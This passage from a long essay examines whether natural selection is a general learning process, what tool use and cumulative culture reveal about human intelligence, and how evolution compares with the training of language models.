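The effect was clearest in populations of about a hundred. They contained more generalists than populations that evolved in the average environment, but were less fit on average in the familiar conditions. So ordinary features of life such as noise, cost and uneven surroundings can produce generalisation, but they don't always, and if they are too strong they can prevent selection from learning much.

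These studies suggest that evolution generalises better when organisms are no more complex than they need to be. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, proposes that greater complexity can help. He illustrates generalisation by contrasting an animal that recognises the exact outline of a rattlesnake with one that recognises what snakes have in common. Machine-learning researchers have found that very large networks, with more adjustable numbers than they seem to need, often generalise better than smaller ones. Frank regards natural selection as a learning algorithm, so he expects organisms with more complex gene regulation to generalise better too, and suggests that this may have been a major force in the history of life.

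Both could be right, because a large network can settle on a simple solution during training, whereas Rappeport and Nitzan's formulas never change during a run, so their complex organisms can't become simpler. But Frank applies a finding about artificial networks to genomes, which assumes that selection on genomes is enough like the training of those networks for the finding to hold. That assumption is part of what someone who doubts the comparison would dispute.

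### What selection cannot learn

Even a selection process that generalises well may be unable to learn some things. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant developed a way to study which abilities natural selection can produce in a realistic time. In *Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009), an organism chooses between two responses, such as making a protein or not, depending on *n* conditions, each on or off. An ideal rule gives the best response to every combination of conditions. The organism's performance is the share of cases in which its response matches the ideal rule minus the share in which it doesn't, so performance ranges from −1 to 1.

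Valiant calls a class of rules evolvable if selection can reliably bring performance as close to 1 as desired, for any ideal rule in the class and from any starting point. The numbers of generations, variants per generation and trials per variant must grow no faster than some fixed power of *n* and of the accuracy required. For 100 conditions, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Selection can use only each variant's overall performance, not which cases the variant got wrong.

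Rules that require several conditions to be on at once are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose the best rule is to respond only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all on. An organism that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. A mutation that makes it respond only when condition 1 is on reduces this to 3/8. Adding condition 2 reduces it to 1/8, and adding condition 3 reduces it to zero. Each step is a large enough improvement for selection to favor it.

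Parity rules are not evolvable. One such rule is to respond only when an odd number of conditions 1, 2 and 3 are on. An organism that has the right rule for conditions 1 and 2 but ignores condition 3 is wrong whenever condition 3 is on, which is half the time. It does no better than an organism that responds at random, so selection does not favour it. The fitness landscape is flat except for a single peak at the correct rule.

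More flexible rules have the same problem. With 100 conditions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible parity rules, and any response an organism might have can reach a performance of 0.1 on at most 100 of them, so selection would almost never find a variant noticeably better than chance.

A student with pencil and paper could solve the same problem. Each example, with its conditions and the correct response, gives an equation. For 100 conditions, a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to work out the rule by algebra. The student succeeds because she can look at individual examples, while selection acts only on a total score. Valiant concludes that evolution in his model is a form of learning, but more restricted than learning in general.

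Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that Valiant's model of evolution is equivalent to a limited kind of learner, as Kanade (2011) recounts in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. This learner can only propose a rule and find out roughly how closely it agrees with the correct answers, a request called a correlational statistical query. It is more limited than statistical query algorithms, which never see individual examples but can get estimates of statistics about them. Feldman (2010) studies that broader setting in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*.

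The proof shows that selection can learn only what a learner given rough overall scores can learn. It also shows that if such a learner can master a class of rules efficiently, some way of representing and mutating organisms lets selection do so too. Selection is therefore general in an exact sense, although real genomes may not have a suitable representation.

Selection may also be unable to learn some fairly ordinary rules. Kanade reports that it can't reliably learn rules that add up weighted conditions and respond when the total passes a threshold, if the method has to work no matter how common each combination of conditions is. But selection can learn many of these rules if organisms get partial credit for responses that are nearly right.

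Valiant doesn't think parity rules are a problem for biology, because his theory predicts that evolution doesn't rely on them. He suggests that life evolved in stages, and that in each one the environment and the results of earlier stages happened to put a new target within reach. If so, what selection can achieve depends partly on the order in which organisms face problems. The Avida experiment fits this picture, since its digital organisms evolved the hardest operation only when the researchers also rewarded easier ones.

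Natural selection's limits don't rule it out as a general learner, because no learner can master everything, as Legg proved for predictors. But "general" can't mean that natural selection could solve any problem a human could.

### A general process is not a theory

Natural selection can reasonably count as a general learning process because it follows Bayes' rule when it sorts existing variants, can generalise under the right conditions, and can learn a wide but limited class of rules.

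Even if natural selection was a general learning process, it is still an example of making intelligence without first having a general theory, so the answer to the builder's question doesn't change. A population can follow Bayes' rule without any of its members knowing the rule, just as a stone's fall follows the law of gravity whether or not anyone knows the law.

Even if the process matters more than whether anybody understood it, engineers also have general learning processes, including gradient descent, which Frank's equation covers along with natural selection. If intelligence requires only a general process, engineers may already have what they need. Natural selection produced intelligence without an explicit theory, so the argument doesn't show that engineers must find one first. They could still fail because gradient descent differs from natural selection in some important practical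 way.

The counterargument is stronger on compactness, because natural selection has a compact theory, with three conditions and a formula that fits on one line. But that theory explains how problem-solving animals came to exist, not how they solve problems, so it is not a general theory of intelligence. Ngo's remark that the theory of evolution doesn't help anyone build a better bird applies here too.

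Learning theory comes closer. Kouvaris and colleagues used it to predict which conditions would help a gene network generalise, and the predictions held in their simulations. The same principles therefore explain something about both evolving populations and artificial networks. If Watson is right that using good building blocks is a kind of intelligence, learning theory may be part of a general theory of intelligence. Learning theory would still leave out much, such as how people reason about things they have never encountered.

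The student who solves the parity problem also shows that a mind can be more general than the process that made it. Selection can't learn an arbitrary parity rule in Valiant's model, but it produced people who can, using algebra they learn from others. So even a complete theory of what natural selection can learn might not explain what people can learn.

A general process can produce specialised mechanisms. The best networks in the insect experiment kept the four parts of the body separate, and natural selection produced spiders that can hunt from birth. The human mind could be a collection of specialised programs, as Tooby believes, even if a single general process built them. To find out whether it is, researchers have to study what human minds can do and how they do it.

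## What tool use and technology show about human intelligence

Evolution never selected humans for building rockets, but engineers with much the same brains as prehistoric hunter-gatherers put people on the Moon in 1969. Yudkowsky, among others, infers that selection for older tasks, such as making spears and dealing with neighbours, produced an ability that also works on problems our ancestors never faced. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, describes a "standard narrative" that takes this further, in which artificial general intelligence is the next step on a path that began with stone tools on the African savannah.

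Rocket design is so unlike anything in prehistoric life that success at it counts as generalisation, but it is much less clear what generalised. It could be a single general mechanism in the brain, or a collection of older mechanisms, such as those for picturing objects and following speech, that people have learned to use for new purposes. Or much of the generality might belong to culture, since no engineer worked out rocketry alone.

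### The long record of stone tools

| Approximate date | What appears |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million years ago | Stone flakes at Lomekwi in Kenya, the oldest tools anyone has claimed to find |
| 2.6 million years ago | Sharp flakes struck from cobbles, known as Oldowan tools |
| 1.76 million years ago | Handaxes, which their makers shaped on both sides |
| 300,000 years ago | Flakes struck from specially prepared stones, and the oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* |
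| 60,000 years ago | Probable arrowheads in southern Africa |
| 10,000 years ago | Farming |
| 5,000 years ago | Cities and writing |
| AD 1712 | Newcomen's steam engine |
| AD 1969 | People on the Moon |

Humans and related species made handaxes for well over a million years, or more than 40,000 generations. Later handaxes were often thinner and more regular, but the basic design stayed the same. The archaeological record exaggerates the lack of change, because wood, hide and fibre usually rot. Even so, it doesn't show the steady progress one might expect from a species that could invent whatever it needed.

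Brains grew for much of this time. Early human relatives such as *Australopithecus* had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, and ours average about 1,350. Tripling in three million years means growth of roughly one part in 100,000 per generation. By 300,000 years ago some skulls were already within the modern size range, so nearly all the technology in the lower half of the table came after most of the growth.

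*How minimal is our intelligence?* compares the fossil record of brain size with the dates of early technologies. Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, was a trading village about 6,000 years ago and later became the largest city in the world, with 65,000 people. Brain growth can't explain this change. Only about ten generations separate Newcomen's steam engine from the Moon landing, far too few for natural selection to have redesigned the brain.

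Brain growth may still explain why people could eventually build cities when chimpanzees could not. Klotz notes that our brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, so a large brain must have brought benefits long before there were any cities. One proposal is that primates needed larger brains to manage life in larger groups. Another is that better food allowed our ancestors to have smaller guts, which freed energy for the brain. These proposals address how a large brain evolved but not why it can also do algebra.

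Brain size is also an imperfect guide to toolmaking. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from the Indonesian island of Flores, had a brain about as big as a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists have found stone tools with its remains.

### A scaled-up primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in a small sample. In 2009 she and her colleagues reported that human brains have about 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, and most of the rest are in the cerebellum at the back.

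These numbers are close to what Herculano-Houzel would expect of a primate with a brain as large as ours. In rodents, neurons get bigger as brains get bigger, so a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs about 35 times as much. Primate neurons change little in size, so a primate brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only about 11 times as much. A large primate brain can therefore hold many more neurons than a rodent brain of the same size. She concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain and that its number of neurons can be explained without special rules.

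If that is right, selection may have reached human intelligence mostly by making more of something that already existed. This fits equally well with a single general mechanism that improves with size and with many specialised mechanisms that grew together, because a count of neurons doesn't show what the neurons do.

An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. This suggests that the number of neurons in the cortex matters more than the total. In 2014 researchers estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice as many as a person. They used a different counting method, so the comparison isn't exact, but if the estimate is even roughly right, having many cortical neurons is not enough to produce technology. Whales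 also have no hands and can't light fires, which may help explain why they have no technology.

Others doubt that our brain is ordinary even for a primate. It is about three times as large as expected for our body weight. Herculano-Houzel answers that gorillas and orangutans are the exceptions, with unusually large bodies for their brains. In 2019 Ian Miller, Robert Barton and Charles Nunn took the primate family tree into account and still found that brain size had increased exceptionally on the human branch. A bundle of fibres connecting areas involved in language also extends much further into the temporal lobe in people than in chimpanzees. The brain grew in a familiar way, but its connections also changed, and nobody knows how much of our ability comes from each.

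### Know-how that builds up over generations

About 60,000 years ago, people began to spread into a wider range of habitats than any other species, according to *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (Arizona State University, 2019). They needed kayaks in the Arctic and fishing weirs in the Amazon. Tooby and others explain this spread by our ability to reason about causes, which lets us invent what a place requires. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the biologist Peter Richerson think most explanations give too much credit to individual intelligence. They explain the spread by cumulative culture, in which people copy techniques, keep the modifications that work, and pass them on.

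*Book Review* (2019), Scott Alexander's review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, retells Henrich's evidence from European expeditions that starved in Arctic regions the Inuit regarded as rich hunting grounds. The explorers were mostly strong young men, often picked for their intelligence and education, so they should have survived if general intelligence were enough to live anywhere. However, they had little time and were often ill, so their deaths show that people can't quickly reinvent what the Inuit knew, but not whether they could do it in fifty years.

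His other well-known case is bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. In parts of the Amazon, people scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave some of it to stand for days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but someone who stopped there could poison her family for years without connecting the illness to the food. She is safer if she follows every step without asking what it is for. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* objects that such a technique works only while conditions stay the same. If the usual materials run out, a person who knows the reason for each step is much better placed to find a substitute.

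Copying is rarely exact, so know-how can be lost as well as gained. In 2004 Henrich described this with a simple model. Everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled member. The typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread *β*, and occasionally one is better than the original. The average skill then changes in each generation by:

change = *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*) − *α*

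If *α* is 5 times *β*, a group needs 84 people to keep improving. If *α* is 5.5 times *β*, it needs 138. A group of 100 would therefore gain skill in the first case and lose it in the second, though the typical copying error differs by only 10%. Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania seem to have given up some kinds of tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but archaeologists dispute both the evidence and the explanation.

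Laboratory experiments give the model some support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of cultural evolution experiments, improvements are more likely to accumulate when transmission is accurate, for example through teaching, and when groups are larger or partly connected.

Culture alone can't produce advanced technology in a species with brains as limited as an ant's. Henrich argues that human know-how and brains grew together. Once there was something worth learning, natural selection favoured people who were better at learning it, and they added to it.

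### Experiments with a wheel

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi (2019) tested whether a tool can improve without anyone understanding it better. They built a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track, with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each weight could go in 12 positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings. The wheel's time to the end depends on two things. Weights near the hub let it spin up faster, and a centre of mass that starts high and towards the slope gives it a better start.

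The researchers put 70 French students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries and received money for fast wheels. Each student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Afterwards, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs.

On their final tries, the first students in the chains had wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour. The fifth students' wheels averaged 145.7, close to the maximum of about 154 and roughly 70% of the possible improvement over the first students' average. The two groups' average scores for understanding were 4.60 and 4.47 out of 10, so there was no sign that people understood the wheels any better.

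Another 70 students could also write a theory for the next person, but this made little difference to the wheels' speed. Of the 56 who inherited a theory, only 6 received one that mentioned both relevant factors. Inheriting a theory about only the weights' distance from the hub narrowed students' search. They mostly tried balanced wheels, and they understood the effect of distance better but the other factor worse.

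François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud had been developing the opposite view. In *The elephant in the room*, they argue that cumulative technology depends on technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical objects behave and apply that to new cases. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak's team identifies a possible flaw in the 2019 test. Each question offered a "no difference" option, which was always wrong. Students who assumed that each option was right about a third of the time would have lost points by choosing it.

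Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel, wrote two new tests of 24 questions without that option, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. In a follow-up, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, people received only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. Their designs still improved and became more alike, as one would expect if they were reasoning toward a good solution instead of only copying.

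Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the task again in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. They used the 2019 questions without the "no difference" option, and scores still had no clear relation to wheel speed. But they also graded people's written theories from 0 to 4, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. They concluded that the original test was flawed because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of wheels. That criticism is fair, but the association doesn't show that good theories caused the fast wheels, because someone who inherits a fast wheel also inherits a better example to write about.

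In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested whether reasoning makes a difference by varying how useful it was, in two experiments with 900 people. Some people adjusted a simulated wheel that they could watch. Others didn't know a wheel was involved and moved four sliders that produced the same payments. For a third group, the computer shuffled the payments at random among the slider settings, so people couldn't use reasoning to predict which settings were good.

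Payments rose over the generations in all three groups, including the one with shuffled payments. People using the sliders earned about 11 pence more per try, out of a maximum of 40, when there was a pattern to discover. Part of this advantage was accidental, since people like to start with all four sliders level, and those settings happened to pay well. In the second experiment, which removed that head start, the advantage was about 4 pence, mostly in the first three generations. Watching the wheel gave no advantage over moving abstract sliders.

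The shuffled group's results are weaker evidence for cumulative culture than they may seem. When payments are random, finding a good setting doesn't help people predict how good the neighboring settings are, so they can improve only by remembering the best setting tried so far. With a kayak, each improvement becomes part of the design that later makers modify. The experiments therefore show that people can keep improvements without understanding them, and that even a vague idea of what works speeds up the search. Saral and colleagues found that such ideas help less when the design is already good and most changes make it worse.

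*Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a study of Hadza hunters in Tanzania, whose bows are sophisticated even though their makers only partly understand the mechanics.

### What crows and apes can do

An animal can use tools skilfully because natural selection prepared it for that particular skill, or because it can work out solutions to new problems. New Caledonian crows, whose skills evolved separately from those of apes, show how hard it is to tell these two causes apart. They make hooks from twigs and use them to pull insects out of crevices. Much of their skill with twigs is evidently inborn. In 2005 Ben Kenward and colleagues reported that four crows they had raised by hand all learned to get food with twigs, including two that had never seen a person or another bird do it.

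In 2002 a captive crow named Betty became famous for bending a straight piece of wire into a hook and using it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube, which she did in nine of ten trials. She may have been applying an existing habit to a new material rather than inventing a technique, because researchers found in 2016 that crows caught in the wild often bend flexible stems in a similar way while making tools. Rooks are better evidence of flexibility, because captive rooks have also bent wire into hooks to reach food, though rooks are not known to use tools in the wild.

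In 2011 Sarah Beck and colleagues found that few children under five thought of making a hook for this task, though most could easily make one after seeing it done. A crow can do better on this task than a young child, so inventing simple tools on one's own is probably not what sets people apart.

Apes are flexible in other ways. Chimpanzees in the Congo Basin use a stout stick to open a termite nest and then a thin probe with a frayed end to collect the termites. An inborn routine for finding insects can't explain the results of a 2006 experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call, in which some bonobos and orangutans took a useful tool away with them and brought it back up to 14 hours later, when they needed it.

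In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about the physical world, such as tracking hidden objects, comparing quantities and choosing tools, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as copying a solution or following a pointing finger, the children got 74% and the chimpanzees 36%. The tests may have been unfair to the apes, because the experimenters were human and the children had grown up among humans. Even so, the results fit Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's view that we differ from apes mainly in how well we learn from others.

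Chimpanzees and orangutans have traditions too, but according to *Young children copy cumulative technological design in the absence of action information*, the "ratchet effect" sets people apart from them. This is the ability to keep adding useful changes to a technique until it is beyond what one individual could achieve alone. It seems to require accurate copying, but perhaps not formal instruction. In a basket-making experiment described in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, teaching was useful but not essential, and people also used causal reasoning to plan a basket and to work out how someone else had made one.

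### The gap between people and chimpanzees

Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about six or seven million years ago. We have two or three times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, arranged in much the same way, yet chimpanzees have never made anything as complicated as a bow. Yudkowsky and Ruthenis take this as a sign that our ancestors crossed a threshold when a modest change in the brain completed or strengthened a general mechanism.

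Something in the brain must have changed, because access to human culture isn't enough. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua alongside their baby son, and tried to treat the two alike. Gua learned some tasks faster than the boy, but in nine months she did not learn to speak.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a different reading in 2018, arguing that natural selection hardly favoured technology, science or the accumulation of culture until very late in our history. A chimpanzee's reproductive success depends on finding fruit, climbing and managing rivals. Since selection had done so little to make chimpanzees good at technology, it isn't surprising if a few simple changes made a huge difference. People are often better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but the gap is much smaller. On this view, once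 selection began to favour the abilities behind technology, science and culture, they improved continuously.

Christiano's reading requires an explanation of why selection changed direction. Boyd and Richerson suggested one in 1996, when they asked why many animals have some culture but almost none accumulate it. The first individual with a talent for learning complicated techniques has nobody to learn them from, so her larger brain brings her little benefit. If the larger brain reduces her expected offspring by 2% and each useful technique she can learn increases them by 0.1%, the talent spreads only where there are already more than 20 useful techniques to learn. A species may stay just short of this threshold for millions of years, then change quickly after passing it.

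That would also be a threshold, but in the rewards for learning rather than in how brains work. Henrich's model has a similar threshold, since a slight improvement in copying can turn decline into growth. A sudden rise in what people could do is therefore weak evidence for a sudden change in how brains work. The AI researcher Quintin Pope takes the argument further, noting that before cumulative culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it.

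Christiano's explanation seems the more likely of the two. It fits the similar scores of children and chimpanzees on physical problems, and the long delay between modern-sized brains and most technology. The threshold view doesn't obviously explain that delay without also invoking culture. But Christiano's reading doesn't rule out a better general mechanism, which could have been among the "few simple changes". The choice affects forecasts because AI developers reward useful abilities from the start, so if Christiano is right, their systems need not repeat the sudden jump that separates us from chimpanzees.

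### Was general intelligence a good adaptation?

Klotz argues that no one has shown general intelligence to be valuable over evolutionary time. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, whereas horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million. Species with large brains didn't survive mass extinctions especially well. One study he cites found that larger-brained mammals face a greater risk of extinction because they take longer to raise fewer young. He adds that only general intelligence has led a species to create threats to its own existence, such as nuclear weapons.

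The comparison with horseshoe crabs is uneven because they are a whole lineage of species, most of them now extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. Our own lineage of backboned animals is more than 450 million years old. The danger we pose to ourselves is not clearly unique either. Cyanobacteria added oxygen to the air more than two billion years ago, which may have poisoned many microbes and helped freeze much of the planet, including the cyanobacteria themselves. Klotz makes a stronger point when he says that 300,000 years is too short a time to judge.

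Natural selection can favour a variant that eventually dooms all its carriers, because it doesn't select for a species' long-term survival. Klotz could therefore be entirely right without weakening the inference from rockets, which concerns what human brains can do, not whether having them is wise. His evidence supports Christiano, because if general intelligence is rarely an advantage, selection would seldom have favoured it, and its late arrival is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce.

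### One mechanism or many

Reading is a better test of the mechanism question than rocketry, because researchers can observe how the brain does it. Writing is about 5,000 years old and most people couldn't read until the last two centuries, so humans can't have evolved a brain region specifically for reading. Yet in skilled readers of very different scripts, much the same small region on the left side of the visual cortex responds to written words. Learning to read seems to repurpose tissue that was already good at recognising shapes and connect it to the areas for speech.

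Technical reasoning may have a similar history. *The cortical thickness of the area PF* links people's scores on a test of mechanical understanding to the thickness of a small area in the left parietal lobe. It finds that skill at picturing objects in space accounts for this link, and suggests that technical reasoning developed from such imagery. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports that people also use their technical-reasoning network when they watch someone else make a tool. People therefore appear to reason about what they copy, which makes reasoning harder to separate from social learning.

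These findings suggest reuse, but they don't exclude a general mechanism. A learner that started out uniform could still develop specialised areas because its parts receive different signals. Reuse may also be a kind of generality. Hanson suggests that a brain could handle new tasks if it had an extra-large set of mental tools and some simple, general ways to search for useful combinations of them. He compares this to single-celled organisms that can live in many places because they make many more enzymes than they need in any one place. Such a brain would contain mostly special mechanisms, but it would also need a general one to combine them.

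Technology alone can't settle whether the mind works mainly by one mechanism or by many. People can read, so the mind can't consist only of fixed programs that each do the job they evolved for. Isolated people also do badly without inherited know-how, which counts against the idea that one brain's general ability is enough to account for technology. Most plausibly, the mind combines reused specialised abilities with fairly general learning, and culture supplies most of the content.

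### What the makers had to understand

Natural selection works without any theory of rockets or of intelligence, yet it produced people who could build rockets. This suggests that whoever selects or trains a mind need not foresee the problems it will later solve. That bears on the builder's question a little more than the bare fact that selection produced intelligence.

Cultural evolution is another process that can produce designs its participants only partly understand. It shows that people can make a good bow without a complete theory of how it works, but it can't show that good design is possible without intelligence, because the participants are already intelligent.

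Rockets themselves needed more theory than bows did. People in China were firing gunpowder rockets by the 13th century, and centuries of trial and error brought nobody close to space. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for a rocket's gain in speed:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second must start out about 20 (e³) times as heavy as it ends up in order to gain 9 kilometres per second. About 95% of its starting mass has to be propellant, which leaves little for engines, tanks and crew. Engineers learned from the rocket equation, before they built anything, why a rocket should drop its empty stages on the way up.

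The same engineers relied on search when their theory was not enough. In the F-1 engine, which lifted the Moon rockets off the ground, the burning gases sometimes began to oscillate violently enough to destroy the engine, and nobody could calculate how to prevent it. The engineers needed about 2,000 full-scale tests, in which they tried one arrangement of metal baffles after another and set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the oscillations died away.

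If building a mind is like building the F-1, engineers could use a partial theory to decide where to look for solutions, then work out the rest through a lot of testing. The wheel experiments suggest that a theory, even a rough one, would help most at the start, when there is still much to improve, and that later gains would depend more on testing.

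## How far natural selection resembles the training of AI systems

Yudkowsky and Soares count both natural selection and gradient descent as search without a theory, but the two processes use information very differently and discard different things. Researchers also disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution.

### The two processes step by step

Engineers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large collection of text. In later stages, engineers reward it for good answers or completed tasks.

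| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genomes, through random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | One set of weights, which gradient descent adjusts |
| What the score measures | Reproduction over a whole life | Each predicted word in pretraining, and whole answers later |
| What guides each change | Which genomes left more copies | An estimated slope for every weight |
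| What lasts into the next round | Genes and, in some species, a little culture | All the weights |
| Number of candidates | A population | Usually one |

Training is much faster when it uses the slopes, which measure how the error changes with each weight. Suppose someone changes all of a network's million weights slightly at random. Typically only about a thousandth of that change (1/√1,000,000) lies along the direction that reduces the error fastest, and half the time it points the wrong way. Gradient descent moves along its best estimate of that direction.

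A population can recover some of this information. If researchers test many random changes and average them, giving more weight to those that did well, the useless parts tend to cancel out and the average points roughly down the slope. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used this method, called evolution strategies, to train networks to play Atari video games about as well as some standard methods. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues applied it to language models with billions of weights and needed only about 30 variants per round. Their models had already been pretrained, so many different random changes could probably improve them.

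The later stages of ordinary training are also closer to natural selection than pretraining is. If a model is rewarded only when its final answer to a long problem is right, the reward doesn't show which steps helped, just as an animal's number of offspring doesn't show which of its genes helped. But gradient descent still uses that reward to calculate an adjustment for every weight, which natural selection can't do.

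### Engineers in evolution's place

The most obvious comparison matches evolution with training and the human brain with the trained network. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) objects that this comparison combines three assumptions. The first is that an automatic search finds the intelligent algorithm. The second is that the search does most of the design, so people don't know how the result works. The third is that the result then thinks by itself with the search switched off, as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes finds any two of these plausible together, but he doesn't expect all three.

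He prefers to compare the human genome to the code engineers write, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult to the trained system. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers. He calls this "intelligent design, not evolution", because he expects people to work out the learning algorithm themselves, using theory, borrowed ideas, and trial and error.

One of his reasons is that automatic search suits some jobs better than others. It makes sense to let a search write a program that recognises trucks in photographs, because the program takes little computing power to run but is very complicated, since it has to cover every shape and colour of truck. Search is less suited to writing a learning algorithm, which may occupy a supercomputer for weeks but rests on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to appear again.

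Long trials limit how much this kind of search can find. Byrnes thinks an early human-level learner might need months or more to build up a basic understanding of the world. Suppose it needs a year, and a laboratory tests 1,000 designs at once and keeps the best. Picking one design out of 1,000 provides at most about 10 bits of information, so twenty years of this would provide at most about 200 bits. That is enough to tune some settings in an algorithm that people have designed, but hardly enough to invent a new one.

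Byrnes adds that a search confined to one kind of network may find a good algorithm in a very inefficient form. For example, computers have fast built-in memory, but a network that can only multiply tables of numbers would have to imitate memory with multiplications. Engineers who knew the algorithm needed memory could use the computer's own, and their version might run many times faster.

He thought his argument was weakest against the possibility that training could produce a system that starts with a lot of knowledge and can also keep learning without further changes to its weights. He doubted this partly because the two aims compete. A model that already knows what is in a biology textbook can pass the exam without learning anything from the book, so training it on the exam does little to make it a better learner. Still, he granted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did some of this.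 Later models come closer than GPT-3 to the system he thought unlikely, because they can take in a long document and correct their own mistakes while they work.

Byrnes also argued that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm directly, but this is less true now. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google evolved short programs for adjusting a network's weights and found one, Lion, that matched or beat the usual human-designed method on many tasks. In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the experience of many agents to discover a rule for learning from reward, which then outperformed human-designed rules on a set of 57 Atari games. These results show that automatic design can sometimes suit learning algorithms, but not that a search could invent a human-level learner, because in both cases people chose what the search could vary and tested candidates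 on problems that needed fairly little compute.

Engineers don't always know why the learning algorithms they design work. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, the network design behind most language models, reported in 2020 that some changes to one of its parts improved results. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". So if engineers take evolution's place, they have to find a good learning algorithm, but they may find it partly by trying things and keeping what works.

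### Evolution as pretraining

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, compares evolution with pretraining alone. In October 2025 he told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy*, that a newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, which it can't have learned from experience. Evolution gave the zebra a great deal to start with, and pretraining also gives a language model a starting point. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning the version that engineers can carry out. But he warns against taking the comparison too far, because imitating documents from the internet produces something more like "ghosts" than the animals that evolution produced.

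Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. The relative sizes of genomes and models support him. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's language model Llama 3 takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is about 180 times as much as the human genome holds. A pretrained model therefore has room for facts that an organism would have to learn because its genome could not hold them.

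Karpathy replied that pretraining gives a model both facts and general methods for solving problems, including the ability to learn from examples in the text it is currently reading. For example, given several pairs of numbers that lie on a line, a suitably trained network can work out the line and predict the next value with no change to its weights. Some researchers have found signs that networks do this by something like gradient descent inside their layers. Karpathy suspects that models rely too much on remembered facts, and would like to remove much of that knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving methods. That core would be closer to what Patel thinks evolution supplies.

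Patel also compared how much a model stores per piece of text during pretraining and while answering a question. Llama 3 was pretrained on about 15 trillion pieces of text, so its weights have room for only about 0.07 bits per piece. While it answers a question, its temporary memory grows by about 320 kilobytes per piece, which is some 35 million times as much. The comparison measures storage space, not understanding, but it helps explain why a model gives only vague answers about a book from its training and can give detailed ones about a chapter in its prompt.

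Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques for learning from reward, thinks pretraining is the wrong place to begin. He told Patel in September 2025 that people and animals learn by trying things, and that imitation is not basic to how they learn. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He argues that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximate picture of it always needs updating.

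The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever points to a different gap in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, where he says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Evolution might explain part of this, since our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years and may have passed on a great deal that helps with both. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and our ancestors didn't evolve to do either. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning, and not just a better starting point. If he is right, pretraining may substitute for what evolution supplied in vision and movement but still lack this better way of learning, which is evolution's most useful product.

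### The learning that evolution threw away

Soares predicts that AI systems will at some point take a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in ability across many fields at once. His main example is the human leap from making stone tools to landing on the Moon. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that this leap had a cause that AI training lacks.

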